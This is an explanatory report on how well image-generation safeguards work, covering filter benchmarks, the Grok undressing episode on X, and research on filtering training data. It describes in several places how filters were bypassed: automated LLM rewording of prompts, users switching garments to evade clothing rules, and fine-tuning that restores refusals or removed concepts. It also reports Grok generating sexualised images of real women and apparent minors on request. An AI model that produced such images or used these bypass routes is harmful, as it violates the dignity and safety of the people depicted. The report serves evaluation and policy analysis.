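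| Filter | What it examines | Explicit prompts that succeeded | Borderline prompts that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 97.6% | 92.3% |
| Word list | Prompt | 2.1% | 1.1% |
| NSFW text classifier | Prompt | 1.3% | 7.3% |
| NSFW image classifier | Picture | 17.2% | 10.9% |
| Q16 | Picture | 83.4% | 83.7% |
| All four | Both | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Q16 looks useless here because it is mainly good at recognising other kinds of disturbing picture. It let through only 18.0% of the bloody content, while the image classifier that did well on pornography let through 67.0%. Combining filters with different strengths helps because they are more likely to make different mistakes. Across all 14 categories, 8.9% of the prompts still got past the combination.

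The excellent result for the word list is misleading because the list was built from the test prompts. Zhang and colleagues had a language model extract keywords from those prompts and put the most frequent ones on the list, including "kissing", "cash" and "clown". A public service that used the list would refuse requests for pictures of weddings, shops and children's parties. The researchers did not test any of the filters on harmless prompts, so the combination, despite its perfect score, may wrongly block a great many of them.

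Text filters also beat image filters in this test, although a finished picture usually reveals more than the prompt. This is probably because the researchers rewrote the prompts to make the risky meaning clear and dropped those that did not produce a risky picture. Most text filters were much worse at catching the I2P prompts, which avoid explicit terms.

Zhang and colleagues then used five automated methods to rewrite 50 prompts from each category to get past the filters. Four of the methods each got at most 8% of the explicit prompts past the full combination. The fifth, which uses language models to reword requests indirectly, got 48% past.

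The filters' errors were plainly not independent here. Against the filters one at a time, the fifth method succeeded for 54%, 56%, 58% and 82% of the explicit prompts. If the errors were independent, multiplying those rates would predict 14% success against the combined filters. The right prediction is somewhat higher, because some rewritten prompts would not have produced a sexual picture even without a filter, but it is no more than about 26%. The method could also learn from each refusal which requests a particular set of filters would accept, as a determined person would, and this probably explains part of the gap between the predicted and observed rates.

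Stable Diffusion 1.4 is an old model with add-on filters, so these numbers don't apply to current commercial products. In *A Safety Report on GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro, Qwen3-VL, Doubao 1.8*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested two such products, Google's Nano Banana Pro and ByteDance's Seedream 4.5, through their developer interfaces. They sent each model 315 openly harmful prompts on eight subjects and counted a response as safe if the model refused or drew a harmless picture.

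Nano Banana Pro responded safely to 52% of the prompts and Seedream 4.5 to 40%. The study's own ranking gives 60.00% and 47.94% for the same test. Those figures correspond to 189 and 151 of the 315 prompts, so the lower pair is probably an average that weights the eight subjects equally. Both models refused about 21% of the prompts, so the difference between them comes from the images they generated for the rest.

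The tests are too different to compare either pair of figures with OpenAI's 98.9%, which looks much better. Violent and disturbing prompts caused many of the failures, with more than 69% and 76% of their outcomes unsafe. The researchers used the benchmark's definition of harm, and a company may well allow some horror pictures that the benchmark counts as failures. Sexual prompts were refused more often, up to 52% of the time.

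Ma and colleagues also attacked the two models with two published methods, using 100 prompts per subject for each. The results for nudity were as follows.

| Method | Image model | Refused | Harmless picture | Harmful picture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simpler method | Nano Banana Pro | 3% | 94% | 3% |
| Simpler method | Seedream 4.5 | 22% | 74% | 4% |
| Stronger method | Nano Banana Pro | 2% | 73% | 25% |
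| Stronger method | Seedream 4.5 | 58% | 30% | 12% |

The study concludes that Nano Banana Pro is more robust than Seedream 4.5, with an average worst-case safe rate of 54.00% against 19.67%. The researchers counted only harmless pictures as safe here and left out refusals, which protect the person in the picture just as well. Under the stronger method, users obtained a nude 12% of the time from Seedream 4.5 and 25% of the time from Nano Banana Pro. Seedream 4.5 fell behind overall mostly because of hateful prompts, where 84% of its outcomes were harmful.

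The models also fail in different ways. Nano Banana Pro tends to draw a toned-down version of a harmful request, which gives ordinary users a picture but is only safe if the model tones it down enough. Seedream 4.5 more often refuses sexual requests outright, and when it fails to refuse, it often produces distorted or abstract bodies. Both reliably stopped photorealistic nudity but were weaker on painted or sketched nudes. This protects real people better than the reverse would, but it doesn't help when the drawing shows a child.

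Both studies tested only images generated from text, so neither measured how often a model alters a photograph of a real person when asked. Ma and colleagues did include prompts about personal rights and privacy in a test based on Chinese rules for generative AI, and found that both models often failed to detect the violation and generated the image.

The UK's AI Safety Institute, a government body that tests AI models, has found ways past the safeguards of every system it examined, according to TechCentral.ie's *Vulnerability in ChatGPT makes violent and explicit images possible*.

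### Acceptable requests that the checks block

OpenAI tested Images 2.5 only with prompts meant to break the rules, so the results don't show how often the checks block acceptable requests. A system that refused every request would have scored a perfect 0% for prohibited pictures. Without the rate of wrongful blocks, nobody outside the company can tell how much of the protection comes from accurate checks and how much from excessive caution.

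Even a small error rate matters when people make so many images. Users make about 4 billion images a week with OpenAI's tools, according to CIOL's *OpenAI Images 2.6 Brings GIF Creation and 50% Faster Generation* (2026). If they also made 4 billion requests a week, one request in 1,000 was prohibited, and the checks caught 99% of those, the checks would block 3.96 million prohibited requests and miss 40,000. These figures don't include acceptable requests that the checks wrongly block.

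| Acceptable requests blocked | Wrongful blocks per week | Share of all blocks that are wrongful |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 40 million | 91% |
| 0.1% | 4 million | 50% |
| 0.01% | 400,000 | 9% |

Suspending accounts after one blocked request gives abusers fewer chances to get past the checks, but it could also suspend innocent users, as the invented rates in this example illustrate. A company can instead look for several blocked requests with a common aim, which innocent users will rarely make.

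Adding checks that make different mistakes catches more harmful material but also wrongly blocks more acceptable requests. If three checks each wrongly block 0.1% of acceptable requests and never make the same mistake, together they block 0.3%. A company can reduce these errors by requiring two checks to agree before it blocks a mild case.

Strict filters are often criticized for blocking acceptable requests about art, health information and sex education. The criticism is well founded, because these requests look most like prohibited ones. Suppose they make up 1% of all acceptable requests, and the checks block a fifth of them but only 0.1% of the rest. The checks would then wrongly block only about 0.3% of acceptable requests overall, but two thirds of those blocks would fall on that 1%. Someone preparing a leaflet on breast examination, for example, would have about one request in five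 blocked. A company could reveal this disparity by publishing its wrongful blocks by subject instead of as a single average.

Providers mostly say that mistakes are occasional and that they are working on them. Stability AI, the company behind later versions of Stable Diffusion, acknowledges that its filters sometimes flag pictures when the user didn't ask for or intend anything inappropriate. The system then blurs the picture or doesn't make it. The company doesn't charge for blurred pictures. It asks users to report mistakes with details of the prompt, and uses the reports to improve the filter.

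This policy is reasonable, but it only partly answers the complaint. A nurse who isn't charged for a failed picture still needs one. Stability AI learns only about the mistakes that people report, and some will not want to send a support team the text of a request about their own body. The company publishes no error rate with this explanation. Customers can also apply to replace its filters with their own. This suits a medical publisher, but it works only if the replacement filters are adequate.

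A quick second review for anyone who objects to a blocked painting or medical diagram would help more.

### Why outsiders cannot test for child abuse images

Anyone can test whether an image model draws nude adults by sending it prompts and counting the results. Testing for child abuse images in the same way would mean trying to create them, and succeeding is a crime whatever the tester's intentions. As a result, there is the least independent evidence on how well filters block child abuse images, even though failures matter most there.

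Testers rely on substitutes for a full test, such as sending written requests to the filters with the image model disconnected and counting how many they refuse. This is cheap, and it is safe because no picture is created, but it leaves out the output check. In the April test of Images 2.0, which covered all subjects, the output check caught more prohibited pictures than the prompt check did.

Another substitute is to test separately whether a model draws sexual pictures of adults and whether it draws realistic children in ordinary scenes. A model that can do both may be able to combine them, which is also the reasoning behind proposals to remove children from training data. But the result is only a warning sign, because it doesn't show how often the complete system would fail, and a model could pass or fail the real test for reasons that neither separate test reveals.

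Tests of a classifier on real abuse images, such as the one OpenAI ran with NCMEC, measure how well it recognises existing pictures, not whether a user could get a particular image generator to make a new one.

In November 2025, the British government proposed an amendment to its Crime and Policing Bill that would let ministers authorise AI developers and child-protection organisations such as the IWF to test whether a model can produce child abuse images. The testers would work under conditions meant to keep any illegal material secure and protect the staff who see it. Only selected organisations would get permission, so an ordinary university researcher would still have no right to run the test. The permission also wouldn't oblige any company to have its model tested.

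American law had no general exception for safety testing when OpenAI raised the problem in 2025, and the TAKE IT DOWN Act of that year does not create one. An American company that wants to know whether its generator can make child abuse images therefore has to rely on substitutes for direct testing, or on what its filters catch when users try to make them.

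## Grok's sexualised images of real people, and the safeguards that were missing

In late December 2025, the social network X let its users alter photographs on the site with one click, using Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, which also owns X. Within days, users were asking Grok to undress women and children in photographs that other people had posted.

### From the editing button to the blocks

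In August 2025, xAI introduced a "Spicy Mode" that let people generate adult content, including full nudity, on Grok's own website, according to *AI-generated Image Abuse* (2026), a policy brief from AI Forensics, a European non-profit that investigates online platforms. Grok also has a public account on X. Anyone can mention it in a reply to a stranger's post to request a picture, which then appears in the same thread.

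Requests to undress people in this way grew through December. On 28 December Grok's account posted an apology for sexualised images of two girls who looked between 12 and 16. The chatbot generated the apology, so it doesn't establish what anyone at xAI knew or did.

Use of Grok's image feature rose sharply on 29 December, shortly after Musk announced one-click editing. On 31 December he shared a Grok picture of himself in a bikini and another of a rocket with a woman's undressed body on it. In a New York Times investigation, *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026) compared the nine days before those posts with the nine days that began with them. Grok's account published 311,762 images in the earlier period and more than 4.4 million in the later one, about 14 times as many. Musk's posts probably contributed, but the editing button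 was only two days old when he posted, so the comparison can't separate their effects.

Musk first responded on 3 January by warning users that making illegal content with Grok would have the same consequences as uploading it. X then limited image generation on Grok's account to paying users, on 8 January according to Conger and colleagues and on 9 January according to AI Forensics. Indonesia and Malaysia had blocked Grok by 12 January, and the Philippines also blocked it.

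On 14 January X announced that it would no longer let anyone use Grok's account to make "images of real people in revealing clothing such as bikinis". It also promised to stop all users of X and Grok from creating such images in places where they are illegal. The news agency AFP, in a report carried by SpaceDaily, noted that X had not made clear which places those were.

### What the counts measure

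Three groups of researchers tried to estimate how many sexualised images Grok had produced. They used different periods and definitions, and none counted images that a court or regulator had found to be illegal.

*Grok floods X with sexualized images of women and children* (Center for Countering Digital Hate, 2026) gives the largest estimate, about 3 million sexualised images posted by Grok on X between 29 December and 8 January. The Center took a random sample of 20,000 from the 4.6 million images Grok posted in that period, and an AI tool classed 12,995 of them (65%) as sexualised. The researchers also found 101 sexualised images of people who looked like children, using an AI-assisted search and then checking manually that each person was clearly under 18. Each image in the sample represents about 231 in the total, which gives an estimate of 23,338 such images.

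With a sample that large, chance has little effect on the estimate of 3 million. It matters more for the estimate of children, which is based on only 101 images and has a 95% confidence interval of about 19,000 to 28,000. The definition of a sexualised image is a bigger source of uncertainty. The Center counted any photorealistic person in underwear, swimwear or similar clothing, as well as people in sexual poses or situations, so an ordinary picture of an adult in swimwear on a beach would qualify. The researchers didn't collect the prompts or the original photographs, so they couldn't tell whether a picture showed a real person, whether that person had consented, or whether the original was already sexualised.

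The estimate for children could be wrong in either direction. The manual check would have excluded teenagers who look like adults, and the AI-assisted search may have missed some images. On the other hand, an image of a child in a swimsuit is not automatically CSAM, and the researchers took steps to avoid viewing CSAM. The opinion article *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) gives the figure as "at least 23,000" CSAM images. The Center's method doesn't support that, because it estimates the number of sexualised images without making a legal judgement about any of them.

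Conger and colleagues used a narrower definition and counted only women. One AI model picked out the images of women among the 525,000 images that Grok posted between 1 and 7 January, and another judged whether those were sexual. The reporters then checked a selection by hand. They concluded that at least 41% of the posts probably contained sexualised images of women, or 1.8 million of the 4.4 million posted in nine days. Applying one week's rate to nine days is a small weakness. Like the Center, the reporters couldn't measure consent.

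AI Forensics published first. In *Grok Unleashed*, Bouchaud (2026) collected 20,000 images that Grok made for about 8,500 users between 25 December and 1 January. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite classified 53% of the images as showing people in minimal attire, such as underwear or a bikini, and 81% of those people as appearing to be women. A manual check of 100 images gave similar proportions. The sample is not exhaustive and ends just as the surge in sexualised images was beginning, and Bouchaud does not generalise beyond it.

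The same model classified 2% of the images, or about 400, as showing someone who looked 18 or younger. When Bouchaud examined these by hand, he found 30, or 0.15% of the sample, that showed girls or young women in minimal attire, and some of the girls were very young. People often quote the 2% figure as though all of those images were sexualised. The figure also depends on a general model's estimate of age, and the category includes 18-year-olds, who are adults.

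| | Center for Countering Digital Hate | Conger and colleagues | Bouchaud |
|---|---|---|---|
| Period | 29 December to 8 January | 31 December to 8 January | 25 December to 1 January |
| Images examined | 20,000 | 525,000 | 20,000 |
| What counted | Anyone in a sexual pose or revealing clothing | Sexualised images of women | Anyone in minimal attire |
| Share of images | 65% | At least 41% | 53% |
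| Estimated total | About 3 million | 1.8 million | None |
| Young people | 101 sexualised images, about 23,000 in total | Not counted separately | 2% looked 18 or younger, 30 images in minimal attire |

The shares are closer together than the totals, given that one excludes men and another includes every swimsuit. Bloomberg's 7 January figure of more than 6,700 sexual images an hour is also lower than the Center's average of about 11,400. In *Grok Supercharges the Nonconsensual Pornography Epidemic*, Williams (2026) cites Bloomberg's figure and reviews Grok's posts herself, finding politicians, actors, private individuals and children in what looked like school uniforms.

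Musk sued the Center in 2023 over its use of data from X. A court dismissed the case, though an appeal was pending in January 2026. Readers might reasonably wonder whether the Center chose a broad definition to get a large number, but the newspaper's separate analysis used a stricter definition and still found well over a million images.

The best evidence on consent comes from 50,000 posts mentioning Grok's account, which Bouchaud also collected. Of these, 95.3% were replies, and in 97.5% of the replies the person calling on Grok had not written the original post. These figures cover all uses of Grok, including ordinary questions, and about a quarter or more of the posts asked for an image. Even so, they show that people mostly used Grok on other people's posts. Common words in the image requests included "her", "remove" and "bikini". Only 6% of the images showed public figures whom Gemini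 recognised, so most of the people depicted were probably ordinary users or minor influencers.

### Which check failed

AI Forensics stresses that simple, direct requests to Grok worked, so the filters' weakness against adversarial prompts doesn't explain what happened. Either a check was missing, a check failed, or the check worked as intended and xAI's rules permitted the picture. The picture alone doesn't show which of these happened, but xAI's statements and the types of picture that got through help to distinguish them.

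For bikini pictures of adults, the policy was probably the main failure. Williams describes a stated restriction against female nudity, and even a perfect filter enforcing only that rule would have allowed a bikini picture made without the woman's consent. X changed the rule on 14 January, barring revealing images of real people on Grok's account. X also claims "zero tolerance" for unwanted sexual content, which could cover a bikini edit of a stranger, but it seems to have treated this as a rule about removing posts after they appeared.

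Sexualised images of children are different, because the company's own rules forbade them. X also claims zero tolerance for child sexual exploitation, so either a filter failed or there was none for that kind of request. One of Bouchaud's examples suggests there was no effective check on apparent age. A teenager had posted a picture of herself with a harmless request to Grok, and other users replied with demands to degrade or sexualise her. Grok carried out every request he lists from the thread, including an openly sexual one that even a weak filter would probably have stopped.

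On Grok's own website, xAI deliberately allowed adult nudity. A general nudity filter would have defeated the purpose of Spicy Mode, so protecting real people would have required a separate check that recognised an edited photograph or a familiar face. AI Forensics examined about 2,000 conversations with Grok and found that the overwhelming majority of the content showed nudity or sexual activity. Some of it was fake imagery of politicians, and some appeared to involve minors. The organisation reported the latter to French regulators and to Point de Contact, a French body that handles reports of CSAM. It doesn't explain in its brief how it chose the conversations, so they are weak evidence of what most users do, but they show that Grok's safeguards didn't keep out real people's likenesses.

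Ordinary safeguards would have caught much of this. Even a word list would have helped, since "bikini" was one of the most common words in the requests. xAI could have blocked the word while it built a better filter, though this would have meant refusing a few requests from clothing shops and people editing their own holiday pictures. An output filter could have caught many pictures that the list missed. Conger and colleagues link to OpenAI's free moderation tool in their description of their method. If a newspaper could sort half a million of Grok's pictures with ready-made models, xAI could have checked each picture before Grok's account posted it.

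Unlike most chatbot operators, X also knew which account had posted a photograph and which was asking to change it. It could have refused any edit of a person when the two accounts were different. This would have stopped the typical abuse, in which a stranger replied to a woman's post and Grok put the altered picture underneath it. It would not have proved consent, because people also post pictures of others, and someone could save a photograph and upload it again.

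It is harder to establish why xAI did none of this. Vergnolle cites a Washington Post report, based on internal documents, that the team responsible for preventing major harms at Grok had two or three people for most of 2025. Grok had an estimated 83.5 million monthly users in the last quarter of that year. A team of that size could hardly test a new editing feature properly, let alone monitor it. A lawsuit against xAI also alleges that the company didn't adopt industry-standard guardrails.

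### The case that Musk and X made

Musk put the responsibility on users. *Wyoming Woman Joins Lawsuit Against Elon Musk's xAI* (Datta, 2026) reproduces a post of 14 January in which he wrote that he knew of no naked underage images from Grok, "Literally zero". He argued that Grok makes pictures only when users ask for them and refuses to produce anything illegal.

His denial was only about nakedness, so the Center's 101 images don't contradict it. They showed children in revealing clothing or sexualised situations, and the researchers tried to avoid abuse material. The images of suspected minors that AI Forensics reported are more relevant, because most of the content it examined was nude or sexual, but it didn't state in its brief what those particular images showed. His claim that Grok refuses illegal requests is weaker. Ofcom had already pointed out that creating or sharing non-consensual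 intimate images, including AI-made ones, is illegal in Britain, and regulators in several countries thought Grok's pictures might break their laws.

In a statement to The Independent for *‘Abusive’ AI undressing trend is taking over X thanks to Musk’s Grok*, an X spokesperson said the company removes illegal content, permanently suspends accounts and works with the police where necessary. Banning offenders is worthwhile, but it happens after the picture has appeared publicly under the victim's own post, where other people can see and copy it before anyone at X reviews the account.

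Musk has a point that users who ask for abusive pictures are to blame, but that doesn't excuse xAI. The requests were public and repetitive, and Grok's own account published the results, so xAI could see the abuse and was in a position to stop it. AI Forensics accepts that no company can eliminate every harmful output from a generative system, but argues that a provider should answer for whether it used filters and how well they worked. That seems the fairer test, and xAI fails it on the evidence from December and January.

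X and xAI didn't respond to the reporters Conger and colleagues, and xAI sent AFP an automated reply that read "Legacy Media Lies".

### How well the limits worked

Paying users could still request the same images after the feature was limited to them, so the limit was not a filter. Before the change, verified users made 22% of the images in AI Forensics' data, and afterwards they made nearly all of them. If those users had kept making images at the same rate, the total would have fallen by about 78%. Payment records may also make abusers easier to trace. But AI Forensics complained that X had "monetized the restriction" instead of removing the capability, and this criticism seems fair.

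The rules on clothing had a clearer effect. In AI Forensics' samples, the share of images showing people in minimal attire fell from about half in late December to below 10% by 13 or 14 January. The drop came just before or around the time of X's announcement, so the company had probably begun introducing safeguards before it publicised them. The change in who could use the feature may also explain part of the drop. The speed of the fall suggests that X could have acted much earlier.

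Users soon found requests that the new rule didn't cover. Conger and colleagues reported on 22 January that Grok's account largely ignored requests for bikinis but still made pictures of women in leotards and one-piece swimsuits. A rule about particular garments, like a word list, is easy to get around because a stranger who wants to humiliate a woman can ask for different clothes.

The Independent's *Grok flooded X with over 3 million sexualized images* reports that the Center found 29% of the images still online on 15 January. The article doesn't specify whether that means the whole sample or only the images of children, but either would be a poor result for a company that relied on removal.

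Sources disagree about what the separate Grok app and website still allowed. Conger and colleagues wrote that the restrictions didn't cover them and that users could still make sexual content there in private. AI Forensics reported that people could still use Grok to sexualise individuals as of 20 January. But Ofcom states that, around the time it opened its investigation, xAI responded to its concerns by blocking people from generating or viewing images of real people in revealing attire on the standalone service. The block may have come slightly after the journalists' tests, applied only in some countries, or been easy to get around.

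Reuters reporters then found that Grok still generated sexualised images of people on request, even when the user said outright that the person had not consented. Most prompts do not establish whether the person consented, but these did, because a user has no reason to lie about lacking permission. A monitor model that read only the text could have blocked these requests. The finding therefore suggests that Grok's check was missing or ineffective, not that consent was too difficult to determine.

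In June, IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) reported that an investigation by the magazine WIRED had found such images still on Grok's website.

### The investigations

Several governments opened inquiries within weeks. French authorities began theirs on 2 January and California's attorney general on 14 January, and Conger and colleagues also list India and Malaysia. The French inquiry has since widened beyond the pictures. Le Monde reported in March that prosecutors suspect Musk of encouraging the controversy to inflate X's value.

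To preserve evidence, the European Commission extended an order on 8 January that requires X to keep its internal documents and data about Grok until the end of 2026. On 26 January it opened a formal investigation under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. Articles 34 and 35 of the Act require X to assess and reduce the serious risks its service creates (Bellissens, 2026, *European Commission investigates Grok's DSA compliance*). The Commission is examining whether X did this for Grok, and X must submit a special risk assessment of Grok's functions. The Commission also extended an investigation from December 2023 to cover Grok's role in recommending posts. It can impose measures if X doesn't make significant changes, or accept commitments from X if it does.

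X's earlier risk reports are likely to matter in this case. AI Forensics found that they describe generative AI as a significant source of risk without naming Grok. Vergnolle, who has studied X's three annual reports, objects that none assessed Grok even though X had built it into the platform. She also quotes a report that rated the spread of CSAM as a "low risk item" because X considered its controls adequate. She argues that Grok is either part of X or a related system, so X had no right to leave it out.

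The Grok account that produced the flood of sexualised images is part of X, because it answers users in public threads there. A company could argue that Grok's own app and website are a separate product, and AI Forensics accepts that the Digital Services Act did not then cover them. The Commission had not reached a decision when Vergnolle wrote on 3 December 2026. By then the EU had banned AI tools that make such images, a measure Axadle traces to the outrage over Grok.

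Ofcom opened its investigation of X on 12 January under Britain's Online Safety Act. If X has broken the law, Ofcom can fine it up to 10% of its worldwide revenue or £18 million, whichever is greater, according to Indonesia Tribune's *Ofcom Investigates Elon Musk's X Over Grok AI Sexual Deepfakes* (2026). Ofcom has looked at how X assessed the risk of illegal content, how easily users could report it, and how X's moderators handled those reports. Ofcom said at the outset that it couldn't investigate the creation of illegal images in the standalone Grok service, because the Act only partly covers chatbots.

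In October 2026, Ofcom (2026) announced that it had gathered its evidence and would now decide whether X had complied. If it has reasonable grounds to think that X failed, it will send the company a provisional view, and X can respond before Ofcom makes a final decision. Nine months after the flood of images that prompted the investigation, Ofcom had not yet reached a provisional finding.

During its investigation, Ofcom found that users who had not proved their age could sometimes still see pornography on X, and X fixed this. Ofcom then narrowed the rest of the case to X's duties on illegal content and user complaints.

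Ofcom also reported new limits on the standalone Grok service, which belongs to SpaceXAI (formerly xAI). The company stops people with British IP addresses from viewing, making or sharing pornographic content with Grok's image tools. It has stopped its companion chatbots, including one called Ani, from holding sexually explicit conversations with British users. Ofcom sought these limits to keep children from encountering pornography. They apply regardless of who appears in the picture, so real people are still protected mainly by the January rule about revealing attire.

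## Models and apps that run without filters

X could change within days which images Grok would generate because every request passed through computers that Musk's companies controlled. Nobody has that control over an open-weight model, because its developer publishes the parameters, the numbers the model learned in training, and anyone can download them and run the model on their own machine.

### Who decides whether a filter runs

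Input and output filters are separate from the image model, so they protect people only while the operator keeps them on. A company that offers an open-weight model through its own website can check requests and images as strictly as OpenAI does. But someone who downloads the same model chooses all the software around it, and the model works just as well without a filter. This is why users could leave out Stable Diffusion's safety checker.

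People who run their own copy of a model also bypass a service's other defences. The developer never sees their requests, so it can't link repeated attempts, suspend an account or send a report to NCMEC. If it discovers a weakness, it can publish a safer version, but it can't recall the copies that people already have.

Refusals are harder to remove because they are part of the parameters. But anyone who has the parameters can change them by fine-tuning, which means training the model further on their own examples. People commonly fine-tune a general model to adapt it, for example to draw in the style of one illustrator. Fine-tuning can also weaken refusals or teach the model something its developer left out. Some companies sell fine-tuning of their closed models, but they can inspect the training pictures and still filter the results.

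A safeguard in an open-weight model therefore has to be built into the parameters and keep working even if other people change them. The main proposal is to remove certain images from the training data so that the model doesn't learn to produce harmful ones.

### LAION-5B

Developers train image models on huge collections of captioned pictures. LAION-5B, which the German non-profit LAION published in 2022, is a list of links to more than five billion pictures on the web. LAION had tried to remove abuse images by matching known hashes and searching the captions, but in December 2023 the Stanford Internet Observatory identified 3,226 entries that it suspected of linking to child abuse images. Outside organisations confirmed 1,008 of them. LAION withdrew the collection and, in August 2024, published a version without 2,236 links that matched lists from child-protection organisations.

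Cleaning the list helps later models and makes developers less likely to download and copy those pictures again, but it does not change models already trained on the old list.

Removing illegal pictures from its training data also doesn't stop a model from making new ones, because a model trained on ordinary pictures of children and lawful pornography may combine the two.

Thorn and All Tech Is Human, a non-profit that works on responsible technology, therefore recommended in 2024 that developers remove depictions of children from any training collection that includes adult sexual content. Many companies, including OpenAI, Meta and Google, pledged to follow their recommendations. Creţu, Kireev and colleagues (2025) were the first to test whether this would work. In *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation*, they trained models on filtered collections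 and then tried to make them produce the subject that had been removed.

### What counts as a safe model

A developer could remove every picture of a person from the training data. Earlier researchers did this and could no longer get the model to draw anyone, but few people would want such a model. Removing only sexual content is less drastic, but sexual content is hard to define. The developers of Stable Diffusion 2 left out the pictures that a classifier rated as most sexual, and other researchers still obtained explicit images from the model. Creţu and colleagues chose to remove pictures of children, meaning anyone under 18, and included drawings and pictures that show only part of a child's body.

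No one can prove that a model will never draw something, because no one can try every prompt. To define success, the researchers then borrowed an idea from cryptography and described a game between the developer and an attacker. The attacker, who may first alter the model, writes a prompt and receives a picture. The attacker wins if the picture has every property they wanted, which may include realism or a likeness to a particular person.

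Q is the smallest number of attempts that gives the attacker a 95% chance of at least one win, by the same formula as for repeated attempts on ChatGPT. The model is secure against that attacker if

t₁ + t₂ × Q ≥ t_max

Here t₁ is the time needed to alter the model, t₂ is the time needed to make and judge one picture, and t_max is a period the developer considers long enough, such as 20 years.

If the attacker leaves the model alone (t₁ = 0) and each picture takes a minute, Q would have to be at least 10.5 million, about the number of minutes in 20 years. The model could then produce the forbidden picture at most about once in 3.5 million attempts. An open-weight model also needs a large t₁, and the researchers suggest that altering it should take about as much effort as training a new model from scratch.

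Running the game with real abuse images would have been illegal and unethical, so the researchers used a harmless stand-in, a child wearing glasses. Glasses, like nudity, can change how recognisable a person is and how old they look. Paid volunteers rated from −3 to 3 how confident they were that each generated picture showed a child in glasses. A rating of 1 or more counted as a win for the attacker.

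### How many children the detectors missed

Creţu and colleagues compared more than 20 automatic methods that a developer could use to find and remove pictures of children, including age estimators, models that answer questions about a picture, and searches for words such as "toddler" in the captions. They tested the methods on samples from two public collections. CC3M has 2.3 million pictures on all subjects, with tidy captions, and LAION-Face has 34.3 million pictures that contain a face, with messier captions.

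The best method for the CC3M sample found 93.9% of the children by combining a model that read each picture and its caption with a long list of words for children. It also flagged 35% of the pictures that showed people but no children, partly because it matched parts of words. The best method for LAION-Face found 92.4% of the children, but labelling the whole collection one picture at a time would have taken more than 32 years. The researchers therefore used the CC3M method on both collections, though it found only 87.3% of the children in LAION-Face.

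| | CC3M | LAION-Face |
|---|---|---|
| Pictures in the collection | 2.3 million | 34.3 million |
| Share that show a child | About 7% | 11.9% |
| Share the filter removed | 27.2% | 26.7% |
| Pictures of children left (estimate) | 9,800 | 519,000 |

The filter removed more than a quarter of the pictures in each collection but still left many thousands that showed children. In CC3M, about three quarters of the removed pictures showed no child. Commercial developers train on billions of pictures, so the same error rate would leave millions of pictures of children in their collections. Few companies could afford to pay people to label every picture by hand.

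### What the filtered models could still draw

The researchers trained one model on each full collection and one on each filtered collection, using the design of the first Stable Diffusion models. For the same kinds of prompt, the volunteers' confidence that they were looking at a child in glasses was more than two points lower on the seven-point scale when the images came from the models trained on filtered collections.

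The attacker still needed very few attempts. The table shows Q, the number of pictures needed for a 95% chance of success.

| Model and attack | CC3M | LAION-Face |
|---|---|---|
| Filtered model, prompts written from general knowledge | 12 | 9 |
| Filtered model, prompts improved automatically | 9 | 7 |
| Filtered model after fine-tuning | One more than the unfiltered model | Same as the unfiltered model |

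A Q of 12 means that between 22% and 24% of the pictures succeeded. The 20-year standard allows about one success in 3.5 million, so the filter contributes almost nothing toward meeting it. The model trained on the larger collection also needed fewer attempts than the one trained on the smaller collection, which is a bad sign for commercial models.

Volunteers judged the children in the unfiltered models' pictures to be between seven and eight years old on average, and those in the filtered models' pictures to be about 15. Fine-tuning removed more than half of that difference. Because many offenders have preferences about age, the shift might make a filtered model less useful to some of them, but its pictures still show children.

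Fine-tuning a model to draw one particular child is probably the most worrying case, because it creates a recognisable victim. Filtering had no significant effect on this in a small test. The test used pictures of three child actors, rated by five members of the research team, so it could have missed a modest effect. The researchers took the actors' photographs from public social-media profiles and later wondered whether they should have bought posed ones instead.

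The researchers also tested what would happen if a developer removed every relevant picture from the training data. Stable Diffusion 1.4 can't have learned about Sprigatito, a Pokémon character that first appeared in November 2022, after the model was trained. Prompts alone never produced the character. After fine-tuning, one of the researchers judged that 87 of 100 pictures showed Sprigatito wearing glasses. Using a made-up name for the character worked almost as well (85 of 100). So even perfect filtering of the training data doesn't stop someone who can retrain the model from adding what was left out.

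### Playgrounds and mothers

Children appear in pictures of many other things, so removing them also changes how a model draws those things. Creţu and colleagues asked their models for a "playground", a "woman" and a "mother" 50 times each.

Filtering made playgrounds harder to generate for the LAION-Face model but not for the CC3M model, probably because more than half of CC3M's images show no people, which leaves enough empty playgrounds to learn from. In some cases filtering made mothers slightly easier to generate, perhaps because the remaining pictures of them were simpler, but the generated mothers looked older. The filtered LAION-Face model was also more likely to produce something like a painting instead of a photograph when prompted with "woman" or "mother".

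A more selective filter, which wrongly removed fewer pictures, solved some of these problems and caused others. With it, the CC3M model did draw fewer playgrounds. A standard measure of image quality barely reflected most of the changes because it averages over many subjects, so a developer who relied on it alone could easily miss them.

These drawbacks seem acceptable for a model that could otherwise sexualise children, but they would be harder to justify if the filter achieved little.

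### How far the result reaches

Creţu and colleagues conclude that filtering gives limited protection to closed models and none to open-weight ones. The evidence on open-weight models is strong because fine-tuning almost completely restored the missing subject in every experiment, including the one with perfect filtering.

The conclusion about closed models is less certain because the researchers tested training-data filtering on its own, while commercial services also check requests and finished pictures. If a model draws prohibited pictures less often, the other checks have fewer to catch, as happened with the thinking mode in ChatGPT Images 2.0. Developers of closed models therefore still have good reason to filter their training data.

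The stand-in is also imperfect because children in glasses are a common sight and sexual content changes a picture much more than glasses do, so a filtered model might be less able to produce the real combination. The researchers acknowledge this, and add that their tests relied on faces, which some abuse images hide. Nobody can legally check the comparison directly.

Results from text models are more encouraging. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) removed material about biological weapons from a language model's training data, and the model withstood extensive fine-tuning on that subject. Perhaps technical knowledge takes much longer to teach than the appearance of a person or a cartoon cat. If so, filtering training data is an especially weak defence for image models.

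### The nudification trade

Some businesses leave the filters out on purpose. A nudification app needs little technology of its own. It sends a customer's photograph to an image model on a server, returns the result and collects the payment. The operator decides whether to check the photograph or the result, and has no reason to add a filter that would block the images it sells.

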